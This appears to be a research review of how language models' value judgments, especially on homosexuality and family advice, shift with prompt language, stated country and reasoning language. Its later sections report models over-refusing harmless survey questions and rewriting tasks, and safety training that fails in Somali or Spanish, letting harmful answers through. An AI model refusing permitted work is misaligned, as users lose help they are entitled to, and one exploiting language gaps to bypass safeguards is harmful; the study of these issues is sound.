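A low score could reflect weaker reasoning or different values. Some psychologists object that the test treats one moral outlook as more advanced than others, so a model that had learned a strong sense of duty from Hindi texts would score lower. If that were the reason, the model's Hindi judgments should agree well with those of Hindi speakers. But the open models that Farid and colleagues tested matched human judgments worst in Hindi. Weaker reasoning is therefore the better explanation for most of the Hindi result, and probably for the Swahili one, though there is no similar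 comparison with Swahili speakers.

A newer study, *EMNLP* (2025), partly checks this with models in the role of a teacher. In English, models that reason before answering reached higher moral stages than models that don't, and turning on Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode raised its score from 2.68 to 2.81. Such scores therefore depend at least partly on reasoning ability. Many models, particularly Chinese ones, scored substantially higher in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to cultural norms in the training data, but greater skill in Chinese would have the same effect. The study compares only these two languages, so the weak results in Hindi and Swahili still come from models that are several generations old.

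### Language as a clue to the user's country

A user who writes in Hindi is probably Indian. A model could use that clue as it would use the sentence "I am from India". If so, the prompt's language should have little further effect on the answer once the user states their country.

Durmus and colleagues made an early comparison of the two signals in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They asked one of Anthropic's models survey questions in their original form, then asked it how someone from a particular country would answer, and then translated the questions. Naming the country moved the answers towards that country's survey results, although some answers seemed to rely on stereotypes. Translation alone didn't bring the answers closer to the survey results.

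Later work with more models supports the same conclusion. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) report that models often give English-centred answers even when they write in another language. The models were significantly better at giving local answers when the prompt stated the cultural context. They therefore had the local knowledge, but often didn't use it when the prompt language was the only cue.

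Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), compared the effects of prompt language and a stated cultural perspective on a larger scale, with 10 models and 11 languages. Their 63 questions came from the World Values Survey and from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire on work and society designed by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. First-language speakers corrected the translations. Both prompt language and stated perspective changed the models' answers, but the stated perspective did more to bring the answers closer to the public's. Combining the two worked no better than stating the perspective in English. In every condition, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

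A Chinese prompt adds nothing once the model has been told that the user is Chinese. One possible reason, which Kharchenko and colleagues proposed in a 2024 study that *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews, is that models learn about cultural differences mainly from English text. English writers often describe what people in China or India believe, whereas Chinese and Indian writers have less need to explain their own society to each other. If so, naming the country would work best in English, but the model would draw on outsiders' descriptions, including their stereotypes.

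### Ten dilemmas with and without a country

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated the two signals in requests for personal advice. He wrote ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the user's family has chosen an educated, well-off spouse for them and is already making plans, but the user feels no emotional connection. In another, the user has young children and has been unhappily married for years, and both families believe divorce is wrong. The others concern matters such as a wife's career, ageing parents and a manager who is wrong.

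Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma under four conditions:

- in English, with no country stated
- in the local language, with no country stated
- in the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence

The paper covered ten countries, including India, China and Nigeria. Its summary mentions seven languages, but its list contains nine, including English. Google Translate produced all the translations. With randomness turned off, each model answered each prompt once, giving 840 answers in all.

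Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings, though the models often disagreed (the correlation was 0.575).

Comparing the last two conditions best isolates the effect of language, because the country is the same in both. Claude's advice was 0.144 points less individualist in the local language than in English. Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's was 0.094 points more individualist, though this last difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). These differences are small, since 0.144 points equals about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

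The evidence for each model is also fairly weak. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini, and the paper mentions no correction for running three tests. The simplest correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0167, so Claude's result would be borderline and Gemini's would not be significant.

The contrast between Claude and Gemini is more convincing than either result alone. The two models are about three standard errors apart, using standard errors estimated from the p-values. A poor Hindi translation, or judges who rated Hindi answers more harshly than English ones, should have pushed both models in roughly the same direction. Models therefore don't all seem to learn the same set of values from a language.

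The paper also gives averages by country, which combine all three models and all ten dilemmas. With an English prompt and no country, the average was 4.23. The other conditions gave these results:

| Country and language | Local language only | English, country stated | Local language, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China, Mandarin | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
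| Russia, Russian | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| South Korea, Korean | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Germany, German | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| Japan, Japanese | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Nigeria, English | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 |

For the eight countries with a language other than English, switching language lowered the score by 0.32 points on average. Stating the country in English lowered it by 0.53, and doing both lowered it by 0.50. Stating the country had a larger effect than switching language for all eight, although in Germany it made the advice more individualist.

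The results match what the clue explanation predicts. The average cross-language difference was −0.32 when no country was stated, but it almost vanished when both prompts named the same country. The pattern is clearest in Hindi. Writing in Hindi lowered the score by 1.08 points, nearly as much as writing "I am from India" in English (1.18), but doing both lowered it by only 1.30. If the two signals had worked independently, the combined drop would have been over 2 points.

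This comparison has a flaw, however. The judges' instructions named the user's country in every condition, even when the prompt hadn't, and gave it as the United States for English prompts with no country. If the judges rated the same advice as more collectivist because they believed the user was Indian, that alone could have lowered all three Indian scores.

The Nigerian results provide a partial check. The Nigerian prompt that named no country was identical to the American one, but the judges were told that the user was Nigerian. The averages were 4.17 and 4.23, so what the judges were told made little difference there. When the prompt itself mentioned Nigeria, the score fell by about 0.4, which is good evidence that stating a country changes the advice. It would be easy to run the same check for India by having the judges rate the existing English answers again as advice to an Indian user.

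### The survey codes behind the marriage results

Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with public opinion in each country, and reported that the models were especially individualist about marriage. This comparison is unreliable because the paper misidentifies several survey questions. For both marriage dilemmas it uses Q45, which it describes as measuring attitudes to divorce. In the World Values Survey's master questionnaire, Q45 asks whether "greater respect for authority" would be a good thing, and Q185 is the question about divorce. The survey's published data files also label Q45 as authority (in the United States file) and Q185 as divorce (in the Germany file).

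Three other codes are wrong. The paper uses Q31 for obedience, but in the questionnaire that question is about whether men make better business executives. Q71, which the paper uses for attitudes to authority, measures confidence in the government, and Q75, which it uses for gender roles, measures confidence in universities. Only Q6, on the importance of religion, matches its description.

The errors seem to go beyond the labels, because Germany and India have implausibly similar scores for "divorce" (2.35 and 2.39 on the paper's scale from 1 to 5). A check in which GPT-4o matched the dilemmas to survey topics wouldn't have caught the problem, because it tested the choice of topics and not the codes. The reported gaps between the advice and local values are therefore best set aside, including the finding that Japan is an exception. The comparisons between the four conditions don't use the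 survey figures, so the errors don't affect them.

The advice scores for the marriage dilemmas can also be recovered by adding the average survey figure back to each gap, because the paper calculated the gaps by subtracting survey figures from advice scores. This works whether or not the survey figure measured divorce. The scores are about 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.9 for the unhappy one, compared with 3.8 across all ten dilemmas. The models' advice clearly favoured the user's own wishes on the arranged marriage, but was only about as individualist as usual on the unhappy one. The paper doesn't break these two scores down by language. It also doesn't include Arabic or Swahili, and none of its dilemmas concerns homosexuality, premarital sex or abortion.

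### Chinese prompts and Chinese models

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a similar design with Hofstede's questionnaire. They tested two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models in English and Simplified Chinese. In each language, they either named no country or told the models to reflect the United States or China. They collected 20 complete questionnaires for each combination and used them to calculate scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, which include individualism and respect for hierarchy.

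Averaged over the six models, an English prompt with no country gave answers about 37 points from China's score on each dimension, where scores run from roughly 0 to 100. Switching to Chinese reduced the distance to about 32 points, and mentioning China in an English prompt reduced it to about 26. Doing both reduced it to about 29. As in the other two studies, naming the country brought answers closer to the country's scores than changing the language did, and using the local language as well as naming the country didn't help further.

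Both DeepSeek models' answers were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, although a Chinese company built the models. GPT-4.1, an American model, came closest to China of any model when it simply answered in Chinese. A developer's nationality therefore doesn't predict how a model responds to prompts in Chinese.

The distances need some caution because Hofstede's formulas include a constant that each researcher chooses, and a different choice could move a model closer to one country or the other. Luther and Brown also reworded the questions to ask about "the average person", which invites a model to estimate other people's views. The questions are not about sexuality, and a model could stay close to American views on work while giving different answers about premarital sex.

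### Separating the question from its framing in Arabic

An Arabic prompt usually consists of a question and some surrounding text about who is answering or how, both in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested the two parts separately in *Calibrated to Whom?*. They used JEV, a model TypeSafe released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each available answer instead of writing text.

The researchers had JEV answer Hofstede's 24 questions as 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents of matching age and gender. They then measured how much of the published difference between the two countries its answers reproduced. The question and the description of the respondent could each be in English or Arabic:

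| | English question | Arabic question |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic description | 97.2% | 70.2% |

A figure of 100% means that the Saudi and American answers differed by the published amount in the expected direction. Asking the question in Arabic lowered the figure by 29.5 percentage points on average. Writing the description in Arabic lowered it by 3.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Arabic therefore made the Saudi and American answers more alike, mainly through the wording of the questions. On the statement that employees should never break an organisation's rules, JEV's Saudi and American respondents differed by about half a point in English and hardly at all in Arabic.

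JEV also answered with no description of a respondent, so the prompt's language was the only clue to nationality. Its answers were no closer to the Saudi position in Arabic than in English. It scored 0.06 in Arabic and 0.08 in English, on a scale where 0 is the average position of its American respondents and 1 is that of its Saudi respondents.

The result changed when the researchers asked which answer a survey respondent would choose, without describing the respondent. The Arabic version then scored 0.53, about halfway between the two nationalities, while the English version scored 0.13. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model uses the prompt language mainly when estimating other people's answers. Asking how "a typical person" would rate homosexuality could therefore show a larger effect of Arabic than asking the model how justifiable it is.

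Asseri and Asseri used a single official Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the effect comes from Arabic in general or from that wording. The test also used an unusual model, JEV, which was trained mainly on English, and its questions were about work and society. But the design would suit questions about sexuality well. A researcher could combine Arabic and English versions of the homosexuality item with instructions in each language, using several wordings of both the item and the instructions.

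### The language in which the model reasons

Piper submitted most of her questions automatically, but she typed a few into a chat window and saw that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English and then translated its final answer. This could explain why the advice was so similar in six languages. If other models do the same, the user's language would affect how the model reads the question and words the reply, but would have much less effect on the reasoning in between.

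This can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT-4o, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, gave nearly the same advice about the gay son in every language. Claude may also have worked differently when it received questions automatically, because reasoning is often optional in automated use.

Models may share much of their processing across languages even when they write no reasoning. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models simple non-English tasks with one correct next word and measured which words were most likely at each layer. In the middle layers, the English version of the correct word was often more likely than the version in the prompt language, which became the more likely one only in the last layers. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).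 When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal components to represent smallness and oppositeness, and other components to handle the language of the answer.

If a model represents homosexuality in much the same way whichever language the question is in, its judgments should also be similar. This is consistent with two findings: GPT-4o-mini's answers on sexuality vary little between languages, and the version of XLM-R trained on matched translations gives nearly identical moral scores. But finding the opposite of "small" is much simpler than making a moral judgment. An Arabic term such as *al-shudhudh al-jinsi* may activate ideas of deviance along with the shared idea of homosexuality, so shared processing doesn't guarantee identical answers.

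To isolate the language of reasoning, a researcher can keep the question the same and change only the language in which the model reasons. Here is an invented example with the survey item on homosexuality:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Question in Arabic | 8.5 | 6.5 |

An ordinary study would compare 9.0 with 6.5 and find a drop of 2.5 points. The full table shows that the language of reasoning accounts for two points of that drop and the language of the question for the other half point. If the numbers changed mainly between rows instead, the cause would be how the model reads the question.

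Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these two effects in nine models, using English and Chinese. They used 847 personal conflicts from an English-language forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

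For each model, the researchers measured how much the share of guilty verdicts changed when they switched either the language of reasoning or the language of the story and kept the other fixed. Switching the language of reasoning changed the share by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the language of the story changed it by 3.5. The ratio was similar when the stories were translated by Google Translate instead of language models. The averages ignore the direction of each change, so random changes in verdicts increase both figures, but that doesn't obviously explain why one is twice the other.

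When the story and reasoning were in the same language, most models were more lenient in Chinese than in English. The stories cover many kinds of conflict, and the main results don't separate those about sex or marriage, so the result doesn't explain the relatively high Chinese scores for homosexuality. But it shows that reasoning in a language other than English doesn't necessarily make a model stricter.

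The instruction that changed the language of reasoning also told the model to act as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Part of the 7.2 points could therefore come from the implication that the model was playing a Chinese person, which is close to stating a country. The researchers ran a separate control for style, but the main comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the persona. A plain instruction to write the reasoning in Chinese would be a better test, especially alongside one that tells the model to act as a native Chinese speaker but reason in English.

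Written reasoning also shows only part of what a model does. A model could form a judgment in its shared middle layers and then produce Chinese sentences to support it. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that their instruction changed the verdicts, not that they controlled the model's internal processing. In an earlier version of their study, Farid and colleagues found that the strength of moral vocabulary in models' reasoning differed between languages. The models could have different priorities in each language, or the word lists may capture moral language better in English than in Arabic or Hindi.

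Such a test can't be run on some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini didn't produce Chinese reasoning even when Li and colleagues explicitly told them to. For models like these, a researcher can compare answers with reasoning on and off, where the software allows it. If English reasoning keeps answers about homosexuality similar across languages, the Arabic score should move further from the English one when reasoning is off.

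## Safety training and refusals across languages

If most of a model's safety training examples are in English, the model may apply what it learned differently in Arabic or Hindi. It might refuse more or less often, or hedge more in its answers. Any of these could change the measured difference between languages even if the model's underlying judgment stayed the same.

### How well safety work covers other languages

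Published safety research is mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 review in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises another 2025 review, of nearly 300 publications, which found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention and that the gap was growing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that English dominated every category of study, including benchmarks and training methods. It excluded studies that considered only English, so English must be even more dominant in the field as a whole.

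*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes content filtering and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies, as also still mostly centred on English. But these reviews cover published work, and the large commercial developers generally don't disclose which languages they use in safety training. They may do considerably more safety training in Hindi or Arabic than academic researchers do.

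A model trained to decline harmful requests in English will decline them in another language only if it recognises them as harmful in that language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English requests but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Some of the Somali replies may have been useless rather than harmful, since a model with poor Somali can fail to refuse a request without being able to help with it.

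Training in English can also cause unnecessary refusals in other languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined refusals to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language, a harmless task. Swear words seemed to cause many of the refusals in Spanish. Such words were rare in the texts that models refused in German, Korean and Chinese, and the researchers suggest that a broader mismatch with safety training designed around English caused those refusals.

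In the same language, one model may refuse more often than it does in English while another refuses less often. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma-3-27B refused 72% of harmful requests in English, 80% in Hindi and 93% in Kannada, a language of southern India. Qwen3-32B refused 81% in English, 76% in Hindi and 64% in Kannada. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) offers a possible reason. It questions the common assumption that a model represents danger separately from the language of the request. If the representation of danger depends partly on the language, safety training in English will carry over better to some languages than to others.

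*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, a figure this low can occur even when verdicts in any two languages usually match. For example, if a model gave safe replies 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, its verdicts would match in all 12 languages about 12% of the time and in any given pair about 73% of the time.

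### What happens when researchers drop refusals

Researchers often leave out refusals and average the remaining answers. This does not bias the average if the refusals are unrelated to what the model would have said, but safety training makes models more likely to withhold some answers than others.

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model how justifiable homosexuality is, ten times in English and ten times in Hindi. In each language, the model leans towards 9 six times and towards 3 four times. Its safety training stops it from giving harsh answers about gay people in English, so it refuses the four times it leans towards 3. The training has no effect in Hindi, so the model answers 3 those four times.

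| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards 9 | 6 answers | 6 answers |
| Leans towards 3 | 4 refusals | 4 answers |
| Average of the answers given | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Average of all ten leanings | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Dropping the refusals gives a cross-language difference D of −2.4, so the model appears stricter in Hindi even though it leans the same way in both languages. If it had refused at random, the English average would have stayed close to 6.6.

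A researcher can't observe the missing answers, but she can calculate how much they could matter. Let m be the average of the answers given on the scale from 1 to 10, and r the share of attempts that the model refused. With no answers missing, the average would lie between

(1 − r)m + r and (1 − r)m + 10r.

The lower limit assumes that every missing answer was a 1, and the upper limit assumes that every one was a 10. The range is 9r points wide. In this example, the English average could be anywhere from 5.8 to 9.4, so D could be anywhere from −2.8 to +0.8. The researcher therefore can't tell which language the model is stricter in. In the earlier Arabic example, with two refusals in ten attempts, D would lie between −4.0 and −2.2, so the Arabic score would be lower whatever the missing answers were.

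Refusals can also skew averages over several topics. If a model refuses to answer about abortion in English but not in Hindi, only the Hindi average includes abortion. Researchers can fix this by comparing only the questions that the model answered in both languages, but the comparison will still be skewed if the model refuses a question only when its answer would be harsh.

### Refusals on sensitive survey questions

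Zahraei and colleagues studied these missing answers in the most detail. They gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a survey of Arab countries, and compared the answers with public opinion in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They asked the questions in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish, depending on the country. Some prompts named no nationality, some told the model to imagine being a particular nationality, such as Jordanian, and others asked how an average person of that nationality would respond.

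Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. When English prompts told the model to imagine being from a particular country, LGBTQ+ questions had the highest refusal rate of any topic. "Fit" is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the survey mean, as a fraction of the scale's length, so 1 is a perfect match.

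| Topic | Questions | Refused | Fit of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial or ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Three questions are little evidence for a conclusion about LGBTQ+ topics, though one of the sensitive items was the familiar question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. Almost every instruction-tuned model refused to answer it at least sometimes. At a refusal rate of 42%, the missing answers could move the average on a ten-point question by up to 3.8 points, which is more than the difference between languages in most of the examples so far.

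Zahraei and colleagues describe the LGBTQ+ answers as reasonably accurate and the gender-equality answers as poor, but both have a fit of 0.58, which means an average error of 3.8 points on a ten-point scale. So even when the models answered questions about LGBTQ+ topics, their answers were often far from local opinion, and refusals were only part of the mismatch.

Refusals are hard to count. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, labelled them, and three people who checked 500 of its labels found that 27% of these supposed refusals contained an answer. For example, a model might write that it couldn't offer personal opinions and then give a number. An automatic check found the same problem in about 36% of all labelled refusals. Counting these replies as answers reduced the average gap between sensitive and benign questions from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points across all 26 models, so such replies explain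 only a small part of the gap.

Refusal rates also changed during training. The pretrained 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 was counted as refusing 20.5% of sensitive questions, probably because models at that stage often fail to answer in the requested form. The rate fell to 9.3% after training on example replies, then rose to 18.6% after training on preferences and 35.7% after the final stage.

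During the last two stages, the fit of the sensitive answers OLMo did give rose from 0.599 to about 0.67. Because refusals were excluded, the fit could have risen because the model stopped answering the questions it handled worst. The researchers checked this for the smaller 7-billion-parameter version, using only questions it answered at all four stages. The fit still improved, from 0.513 in the pretrained version to 0.581 after preference training. Further training can thus make a model refuse more without making its remaining answers less accurate.

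Specialising in Arabic didn't make models more likely to answer sensitive questions. ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-specialised model, had the largest gap, refusing sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than benign ones. Two others in the Arabic-specialised group also had large gaps, but these shrank considerably after the correction for hedged answers. Model size didn't predict the gap either. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and had the best fit on the sensitive ones, so safety training doesn't have to produce such a gap.

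### What a model leans towards when it refuses

A refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model has no answer. Even as it begins to refuse, it gives some probability to the numbers on the survey scale. Zahraei and colleagues took these probabilities, rescaled them so that they added up to 1, and calculated the average:

leaning = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k is a number on the scale and p(k) is its probability. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to "I", the start of "I cannot answer", 4% to "1" and 1% to "5". Ignoring "I" and rescaling the rest to total 100% gives 80% for "1" and 20% for "5", so the leaning is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8.

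On sensitive questions, these leanings matched local surveys slightly better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690). The researchers conclude that safety training often blocks an accurate answer rather than erasing the knowledge behind it. They also report making refusals appear or disappear in some models, which suggests that the decision to refuse is at least partly separate from the answer.

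However, the improvement of 0.028 is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. When the researchers compared refused and answered attempts at the same question, using the probability method for both, the difference was 0.025 (p = 0.025). This difference disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions that three models had rated as sensitive. On another measure, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, the leanings still did better on the broader set, but by about half as much.

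The researchers argue that the effect is specific to the few subjects that safety training targets. That is possible, but the finding depends on 29 questions they chose, which makes it less secure than if it also held on the larger set. The measure is also sensitive to presentation. When they reversed the numbering of the options for one model, the fit of its leaning on a question changed by 0.147 on average, nearly six times the difference they were trying to detect. These changes went in both directions and would distort the comparison only if they affected refused and answered attempts differently.

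A better fit also doesn't show that a model was about to express a particular country's opinion. The leanings only weakly indicated which country the prompt had named. If they were simply stricter than the models' answers, they would fit most countries in the region better.

Models can sometimes give the local answer when the question is less personal. A version of OLMo refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality is when told to imagine being Libyan. When asked how an average Libyan would answer, it answered 1, close to the survey mean of 1.1. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models can estimate opinions they don't adopt, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered for itself.

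### Switching to Arabic, Persian and Turkish

On average, the 26 models in this study refused fewer sensitive questions when prompted in the local language instead of English. When told to imagine being from a country, they refused 24.1% of the questions in English and about 16% in the local language. When they were asked how an average person in that country would answer, the rate fell only from 17.6% to 16.4%.

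Zahraei and colleagues write in their main text that refusals rise for questions about an average person. This doesn't match their figures for the sensitive questions, though it could still be true of all 864 questions together. They attribute the uneven changes to safety training mostly in English, which leaves models poor at recognising what is risky in other languages. Part of the fall in refusals might also come from labelling errors, if the small model that labelled refusals recognised them less reliably in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

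As mentioned earlier, the answers matched surveys less closely. The fit fell by an average of 0.050, or nearly half a point on a ten-point scale, which weaker language ability could explain. The average seems to give the three languages equal weight, even though Arabic is spoken in 14 of the 16 countries. For Arabic alone, the fit fell by 0.016 when models answered as a local person and by 0.033 when they described an average one.

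*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, an earlier paper, found the opposite for GPT-3.5, which matched the Egyptian survey better when prompted in Arabic. The improvement came from questions about social values, political interest and security. A small change in average fit can easily go in opposite directions when the models and questions differ, and neither average shows how the fit changed on questions about homosexuality or divorce.

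Models also gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries more often when prompted in Arabic (66.5% of questions) than in English (46.5%), although real opinion differs among those countries. Naming Morocco or Jordan in a prompt may therefore affect the answer less in Arabic than in English.

### Refusals in Hindi, Chinese and European languages

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 Hindi requests in the March 2026 ratings test, the clearest difference in refusals between languages on topics that include sexuality. No other combination of model and language produced comparable refusals. This is unlikely to be chance, since 20 refusals in 20 attempts imply a true rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. But the test used only one Hindi translation, so a single phrase in it could have caused the refusals, rather than Hindi itself. The cause isn't a general rule against answering such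 questions in Hindi, because Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, gave ratings in Hindi.

Piper found the reverse. When models refused a borderline request once or twice out of three attempts in English, they generally didn't refuse it in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese, but they did in French and, less often, in Spanish. The amount of training text doesn't explain this, since Chinese has plenty. Safety training may carry over best to languages that are closely related to English or share its alphabet, but Piper's sample is too small to establish that.

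When asked about abortion, every model typically declined to say whether it agreed or disagreed, whatever the language, so the test provides almost no information about whether their views vary. The models also often refused the question about people who dress or identify as the opposite sex. The answers they did give showed strong agreement, but the refusals could hide less favourable ones.

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), an older study, also found more refusals in English. The researchers collected 699 statements on LGBTQI rights and other social issues from governments, news agencies and campaign groups. The statements were in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish. The researchers asked five models whether each statement was true, and tested the non-English statements both in the original and in English translation.

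The models refused 351 times, 240 of them in response to the English translations. German statements, for example, drew 77 refusals in English translation and 29 in German. Because the statements were the same, a difference in subject can't explain the gap. But one model, Alibaba's Qwen, produced 257 of the 351 refusals. Its most common reason in English was that it lacked real-time information, which has little to do with moral caution.

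The models refused 110 times on LGBTQI rights, more than on any other topic, but the collection also contained more statements on LGBTQI rights than on most other topics. Adjusted for this, the refusal rate was about 6% for LGBTQI rights, immigration and disability rights. So although *CIVICS* supports the finding that these models refused more in English, it doesn't show that they were especially reluctant to discuss LGBTQI rights.

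Yu, Choi and Kim (2025) found a contrasting pattern in *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*. They created questions from Human Rights Watch news reports on 17 topics, including LGBT rights and women's rights, and translated them from English into Chinese, German, Hindi, Korean and Spanish. GPT-3.5 refused most often in Hindi, Chinese and Korean and least often in German.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for deliberately unacceptable replies, so refusing was the right response. When asked about pregnant pupils who leave school in Mozambique, the model declined to give a harmful answer in English, Korean, Chinese and Hindi, but in Spanish it wrote that the girls should be expelled. A high refusal rate in Hindi on this test means that the safety training worked better in that language, whereas refusing an ordinary survey question would mean that the training had gone too far. GPT-3.5 also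 refused unusually often in Chinese when the researchers asked for acceptable replies, which is better evidence of excessive caution.

Yu and colleagues compared each pair of languages with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that the model refused in one language but not the other:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of questions refused in only the first language and only the second. A value above about 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Only 11 of 255 comparisons fell short of that, but with so many questions the test can detect small differences. For the 1,379 questions on LGBT rights, 60 refusals in only one language and 40 in only the other would give χ² = 4.0, which is significant even though the refusal rates would differ by only 1.5 percentage points. The high proportion of significant results therefore doesn't show that the differences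 were large.

The only refusal figures for Swahili come from medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 0.25% in Chinese, or about 6 and 1 out of 400. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash declined none in either language. Refusals on sexuality could be much more common, but researchers would need a reliable way to count them. In *AfriGuard* (2026), an existing multilingual refusal detector that didn't cover African languages scored below 70 out of 100, while one trained on African languages scored above 90. With the weaker detector, an apparent difference between English and Swahili could easily come from counting errors.

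### Can safety training explain the lower Arabic scores?

Refusals alone don't explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality lower in Arabic, since both gave ratings in that language. Safety training could still have caused the difference by changing the English answers more than the Arabic ones. If so, the difference should grow during that training.

Zahraei and colleagues provide a rough test of the safety-training explanation. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo had the largest average difference between English and local-language answers of any model, at 3.67 scale points. In the finished version, the difference was 0.99 points when the prompt named no nationality. This drop is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. However, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 was the most consistent model across languages, so not all pretrained models start with large differences.

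The OLMo comparison counts every difference between languages as positive, whichever language scores higher. Random answers from a pretrained model would therefore look like a large effect of language, and further training would reduce it just by making the answers less random. Only 29 of the 864 questions were sensitive, so the average also might not show a growing difference on homosexuality. A direct test would give each version of OLMo the homosexuality item in English and Arabic, using several wordings, and check whether D becomes more negative. It would also need to report refusals at each stage, because a finished model that withholds its harsh answers only in English would produce the same result.

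## Whether the answer should depend on the language

Whether a developer should remove the difference between languages is a separate question from what causes it. The dispute is easiest to follow using Piper's question from the parent of a gay son, asked here in Arabic or Hindi.

A reply can contain facts (being gay is not an illness), practical advice about the conversation, and a verdict on whether there is anything wrong with being gay. Three possible policies differ mainly over the verdict:

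| Policy | Reply in Arabic | Reply in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in every language | There is nothing wrong with your son, so listen to him and reconsider your view | The same |
| Verdict fitted to the local majority | Homosexuality is wrong, but treat your son kindly | Unclear, because Indian majorities differ by survey question |
| No verdict | People disagree about this, and here is how to talk to him and keep him safe | The same |

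### The case for one verdict

Suppose two boys at the same school in Toronto tell their parents that they are gay. One family asks a chatbot for advice in English and the other in Arabic. If the Arabic reply is colder, the second boy is worse off because of the language his parents speak. People who think the verdict should be the same in every language consider this plainly unequal treatment.

Piper adds that some answers are correct, for example that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does. She doesn't want developers to build a sexist model for people who disagree. She also likes the idea of everyone using chatbots within "a single shared reality" instead of in separate bubbles.

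But a model that condemned homosexuality in every language would also be consistent, so consistency doesn't determine which verdict a model should give. The argument depends on the developer having the right answer, and a wrong answer would reach users in every language. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a chatbot that followed expert American opinion in 1970 would have told parents in every language that their gay sons were ill. Supporters of consistency can reply that the risk of error is a reason to keep revising the verdict, not to give different verdicts in different languages.

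Human rights might provide a standard that doesn't depend on one country's opinion. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues, 2024) argues that efforts to make models more culturally diverse need to be grounded in human rights. It cites the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who traces these rights to modern markets and states rather than to Western culture.

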